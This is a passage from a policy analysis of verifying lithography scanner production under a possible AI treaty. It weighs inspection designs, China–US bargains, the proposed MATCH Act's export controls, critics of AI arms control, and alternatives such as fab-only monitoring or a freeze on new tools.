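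The host could also limit a visit to a random selection of rooms. Suppose a site has 40 rooms large enough to assemble a scanner in, and inspectors may choose 10 of them. If a hidden assembly line occupies one room, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If it occupies three, the chance is about 59%. Four such visits would raise these chances to 68% and 97%, if the host could not move the equipment after learning which rooms the inspectors had picked.

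Finally, the inspectorate could keep the most sensitive data (serial numbers, destinations and lens records) to itself and give other governments only yearly totals and a statement that the tool balance was correct. If something did not match, the inspectorate would tell them at once. The wait for yearly totals would matter more if the inspectorate also had to wait for its data, because scanners could leave the factory in the meantime.

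### What managed access cannot protect

| Cost | What managed access can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Limit who receives the address | Inspectors must know where it is |
| Output | Delay the figures or combine them into totals | The total itself |
| Weaknesses | Hide open machines and repair work | Clues from changes in output |
| Suppliers | Cover labels and keep lens records inside the inspectorate | The inspectorate still needs the lens records |
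| Designs | Cover modules, use coarse pictures, exclude rivals' nationals | Size, shape and layout |
| Sanctions, spying, attack | Restrict and punish leaks | Misuse of whatever other governments receive |
| Delay | Schedule routine visits between tests | Extra time for covering equipment |

Managed access is best at protecting designs, which matter most to ASML, Zeiss and the start-ups. It gives less protection to China's immersion programme, whose main secrets are its output and its suppliers. It also causes some delay. If inspectors come four times a year and each visit stops work in the test halls for two days, a factory running at full capacity loses about 2% of its working time. That is less than half a scanner a year for a factory that makes 20, and about four for ASML at its 2025 rate of sales.

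Covers cannot hide the output, because the monitoring is meant to count it. The inspectorate could withhold even the yearly total from other governments and report only that every tool was in its declared place. But those governments would then not know how quickly China could expand chip production if it left the treaty, which is one of the main reasons for counting scanners.

A treaty could forbid governments from using declared data for export controls, but this would be hard to enforce, since officials who had read a list of suppliers could always say they had learned the names from another source. It would be safer never to give them the list. A factory's address is harder to protect, and after the attack on Karaj a host would take the risk of exposing it seriously. Even if the inspectorate told nobody where a factory was, an intelligence service could follow the inspectors there.

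## Whether states would accept it, and what they might do instead

Every state with a toolmaker would carry some of these burdens, but China's would be the heaviest, and it would learn the least in return. It would have to open to inspectors a program it built to escape foreign controls, whereas the Netherlands would be opening a company that already publishes its sales. China would want something in exchange, and visits to other countries' tool factories would probably not be enough.

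### Equal rules with unequal effects

| State | What inspectors would visit | What the state would give up | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Aishengna, SMEE, the Shenzhen laboratory | Secrecy about output and foreign parts | Protection from exaggerated estimates, and whatever else it can bargain for |
| Netherlands | ASML | Some secrecy about designs and customers | A steadier Chinese market, if the treaty eased export controls |
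| Japan | Nikon, Canon | News of single contracts and prototypes | A count of a new competitor's output |
| United States | Substrate, Multibeam | Early results from start-ups | A count of Chinese scanners |

If inspectors were stationed at every lithography tool factory in 2027, Washington would learn a great deal from their counts and Beijing very little. At ASML, inspectors would confirm a total already published in the company's annual report. In the United States, they would count a few prototypes at most. At Aishengna, they would replace press estimates, which have ranged from 5 to 12 machines a year, with an exact number.

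China would learn which fabs receive ASML's machines, but it probably cares more about how many AI chips American data centres hold. The obvious trade is to open Chinese tool factories in return for access to those data centres. This would require large concessions from both sides, since the data centres contain customers' data and AI models. A token offer is unlikely to work. In 1987 Moscow agreed to American monitoring of its missile plant at Votkinsk in return for monitoring a plant at Magna, Utah, but by 2009 it had no interest in a similar exchange.

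China has not publicly offered a bargain, but its statements leave room for one. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains. Two years earlier, China had sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses of technology, which urged states not to keep trade restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. China did not offer inspectors access to toolmakers in either text. Since Beijing also says nuclear transparency should be voluntary, it would probably discuss inspections of tool factories only in exchange for easier access to foreign technology.

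### What China could get in return

Servicing may be the best thing to offer, because other governments can withdraw it. According to an American Enterprise Institute report by Fedasiuk and Torres, immersion scanners need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site in China. If China has 300 of these machines and their service dates are spread evenly, 150 would miss a service within three months of ASML's engineers stopping work. Chinese fabs could keep some of them running with their own engineers and grey-market parts, but output would probably suffer. A government considering shutting out inspectors would have to weigh that risk.

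Servicing would also help the inspectors, because each visit by ASML's engineers would confirm where a machine was. If the engineers visited each of those 300 machines twice a year, they would make about 600 such checks a year.

Offering new tools is riskier, because nobody can take back a scanner after delivery and it may print wafers for decades. The Dutch would have a strong commercial reason to agree, since ASML sold nearly $12 billion of equipment to China in 2024. Chinese chipmakers would prefer ASML's machines to Aishengna's. But Beijing would be unlikely to close its own program, because a later American government could cut off the supply again.

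Foreign governments could instead let their companies sell parts for scanners that inspectors had counted. Legal sales would leave shipping records, unlike purchases through intermediaries, so inspectors would have better evidence of how many scanners China was building. But China would probably build more of them.

China would have to believe that any offer would last. The United States left the Iran deal while Iran was still keeping to the main limits. Small, repeated exchanges would reduce this risk for both sides. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full agreement in stages. Under a tool treaty, states could start by trading a baseline declaration for a year of servicing, then add monitoring at the factory gate.

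### A rival's veto over domestic deliveries

Under the MIRI draft, China would have to accept much more than inspections. The treaty's Executive Council must approve equipment transfers by consensus, so the United States could block a delivery from Aishengna even to a fab that inspectors visited every week. It might do so because it suspected cheating or because it wanted China to make fewer chips.

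China would have the same power over ASML's deliveries to American fabs. In 2025, ASML sold 179 EUV and immersion machines, about nine times the number Aishengna plans to make in 2027. The rule would apply only to equipment for AI chips, but China would still have far more shipments to block than the United States would. The two governments might come to approve each other's orders, or a dispute over one scanner in Shanghai could stop deliveries to Arizona.

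If deliveries stopped, each side would be left with the tools it already had. That would favour the United States and its allies, whose fabs have EUV machines. The Netherlands would have no vote at first, although its largest company would have the most to lose.

Adding members would make approval harder. If each member had a 90% chance of approving a given delivery, independently of the others, the chance of consensus would be 81% with two members and 59% with five. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may grow, though they want to limit the number of governments whose agreement it needs.

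They want stricter rules for equipment than for chips because they worry about breakout, in which a state leaves the treaty and uses its equipment to make chips. A rough calculation supports their concern. If a factory built 20 scanners a year for five years, its owner's government could leave the treaty with 100 scanners. At the earlier illustrative rate of 95,000 H100-equivalents per scanner per year, those scanners could print enough dies for 9.5 million H100-equivalents a year, provided the state had the memory and all the other equipment.

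A less drastic rule could address the same danger. The parties could agree on a yearly quota of new tools and automatically approve any delivery to a monitored fab that was within the quota. The Council would step in only if the tool balance did not add up. Each government would then know in advance how much equipment its rival could accumulate, and neither could hold up an ordinary delivery.

### Denial instead of a treaty

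Many people in Washington would rather keep lithography tools away from China than count the ones it builds. The American Enterprise Institute report recommends controlling tools by what they can do, whatever the buyer says they are for. It also recommends a presumption of denial for exports of advanced lithography systems to anywhere in China, and working with allies to end the servicing of capable machines already there. If allies refused, the United States could extend its rules to foreign products made with American technology. It has a legal basis for applying them to ASML, whose light sources come from Cymer, in California.

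The report describes such a step as a last resort. It predicts deep friction with the Netherlands and probable retaliation by China, but considers it worse to let China keep buying. On this view, delay has already done harm, since Chinese chipmakers had about two years to stockpile equipment before the Netherlands widened its controls in September 2024.

Congress is considering a similar bill. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced in April, covers all immersion scanners and gives allied supplier countries 150 days, extendable once by 90 days, to adopt matching controls. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their equipment. These could reach foreign products with any American content. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

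The bill targets toolmakers as well as chipmakers. Its "covered facilities" include any site owned by a Chinese producer or developer of chipmaking equipment. Suppliers would need a licence to send parts there, which officials would normally refuse. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have officials consider whether deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers are chokepoints. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips". Aishengna's first deliveries three months later made that claim look too strong, but the company still depends on foreign parts that the bill would also deny.

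The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but it had a good chance of being enacted. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (FDD Action, 2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, lists sponsors from both parties in both chambers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Banks, said that the Senate would attach the bill to its version of the annual defence bill. American Compass and two other conservative groups then urged House leaders to keep it in the final text. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in August that the White House and the tech industry opposed it. On December 3, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported the chip bills.

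The Dutch government has fought the US MATCH Act hard. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) quotes him saying the country "will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip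 restrictions* (2026).

The Dutch may yet give way on the US chip curbs bill. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they criticised American restrictions in 2023 but still introduced their own that year. Their objection still matters for a treaty, because a government that resents Washington deciding where ASML may sell would hardly welcome a council in which Washington and Beijing decided together.

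If the bill passes, it will also make a bargain with China harder to reach. Servicing and parts are among the few things worth offering China, and the bill as introduced has no exception for a country that joins a treaty, so Congress would probably have to change the law first. The bill also requires officials to give Congress a yearly list of covered facilities. If China declared its tool factories, it would help those officials complete the list and in effect give them targets.

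Denial might also leave inspectors with less evidence. If ASML's engineers stopped visiting Chinese fabs, nobody outside China would regularly confirm where the imported machines were. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (2026). Dassen has an interest in saying so, but his argument is plausible for complete scanners, since Chinese fabs that can't buy from ASML have more reason to accept worse machines. It is weaker for lenses and lasers, which Chinese companies still struggle to make.

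### Those who expect China to cheat

Some opponents reject AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a National Institute for Public Policy paper, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours such agreements because it is behind and intends to break them. They say American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They regard China's 2025 action plan for AI and its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as attempts to write the rules in China's favour.

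They also think that counting and capping, the usual method of arms control, does not suit AI. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing that an inspector could count will have changed. In their view, the United States should deny China as much technology as possible and move as fast as it can. (The authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the argument about counting, and that they edited it.)

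The argument about counting is much stronger for software than for scanners. A scanner weighs many tonnes, has a serial number and stays in one place. Dodge and Hochberg themselves put lithography tools first in their list of industrial chokepoints. Inspectors could count scanners without knowing what any AI model was doing, although they could not tell from the count how a state used its chips.

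Their prediction that China would cheat is harder to answer because it rests on what governments do after they detect a violation, and even a perfect count of scanners would be of little use if no government were prepared to act on it. They point out that the other powers knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. The history of the INF Treaty also gives them some support. In 2014, thirteen years after inspections under the treaty ended, the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed five years later.

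But denial is also hard to enforce. As evidence that existing controls work badly, Dodge and Hochberg cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They want stricter enforcement, and cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. A scanner that China builds in 2027 could outlast the chokepoints by decades.

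They also say that China would join an agreement only if it expected to gain an advantage. That is probably true, and it is true of most governments. It is a reason to make the benefits of joining, such as servicing, depend on continued inspections.

### The League of Nations plan

States with older industries could also resist. In November 1934, at the League of Nations' Disarmament Conference in Geneva, the American delegation proposed that every state license its arms manufacturers and report what they made to a permanent commission, whose inspectors would regularly visit the factories. France and the Soviet Union favoured strict supervision. Britain was willing to publish figures but rejected regular on-site inspections, partly to protect industrial and military secrets. Italy also objected. Germany had left the conference a year earlier, so the inspectors would have had no access to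 the country that worried its neighbours most. The talks stalled in 1935, and governments never adopted the plan.

ASML might prefer an arrangement like the one Britain favored in 1935, with declarations but no inspections, because publishing totals does the company little harm and admitting inspectors could do it a lot. If the Netherlands insisted on those terms, China would surely ask for the same.

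### Four alternatives

| Option | What it can detect | What it misses | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool factories and fabs | Tools leaving declared factories; unregistered tools in inspected fabs | Hidden factories that supply hidden fabs | States with toolmakers or fabs |
| Monitoring fabs only | Unregistered tools in inspected fabs | Tools in hidden or exempt fabs | States with fabs |
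| National technical means | New buildings, unusual power use | How many tools a building contains | Nobody's |
| Export denial | Some attempts to buy tools and parts | Tools that a state builds itself | Allied suppliers |
| Freeze on new tools | Any new tool at an inspected site | Hidden factories that supply hidden fabs | States with toolmakers |

Monitoring fabs alone would be the easiest of these options to add to an AI treaty, which would need inspectors in the fabs anyway. It would work best if it covered ordinary fabs as well as those declared as making AI chips. A state could then use an undeclared scanner only in a secret fab, though inspectors would not know how many undeclared scanners to look for. Shipment notices and serial numbers would reduce that uncertainty without stationing inspectors at the factories that build scanners. The United States and Russia agreed to roughly this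 arrangement for missiles in the 2010 New START treaty, and negotiators on scanners might well do the same.

Satellites are the natural fallback if talks fail, because a government can use them without asking anyone. Even without inspections, two governments could agree not to hide construction from each other's satellites, much as START barred its parties from interfering with each other's satellites. Smaller countries would have to trust what the larger ones told them.

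Export denial reduces the number of tools, but other governments learn little about the ones that remain. Suppose a Chinese factory would make 20 scanners a year if it could buy foreign parts legally and inspectors counted its output, but only 8 with neither the parts nor the inspectors. On the earlier illustrative figures, the 8 uncounted scanners could add as much as 760,000 H100-equivalents a year to the uncertainty about China's chip production. A government should prefer the 20 scanners it can locate if it expects the treaty to hold, and the 8 if it expects China to leave. Much of the disagreement between treaty advocates and export-control advocates is about whether China would stay.

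A freeze would simplify the inspectors' work more than any other option. They could seal the test bays at every declared factory and treat any scanner not listed in the baseline as a violation, wherever they found it. They would still have to check spare lenses and look for hidden factories.

Agreement on a freeze would be very difficult. ASML would lose its sales of new EUV and immersion machines at a time when its customers want more than it can build. China would have only the few immersion scanners it had made by then and no working EUV machine, while its rivals kept theirs. A freeze would also take a long time to reduce chip production, because existing scanners last for decades. It would suit a treaty meant to halt AI development, like MIRI's, better than one meant only to keep the leading countries level. A treaty to halt development could also ban new AI chips. There would then be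 no legal new chips to divert, but the world would lose whatever useful work those chips could have done, and inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they weren't making AI chips.
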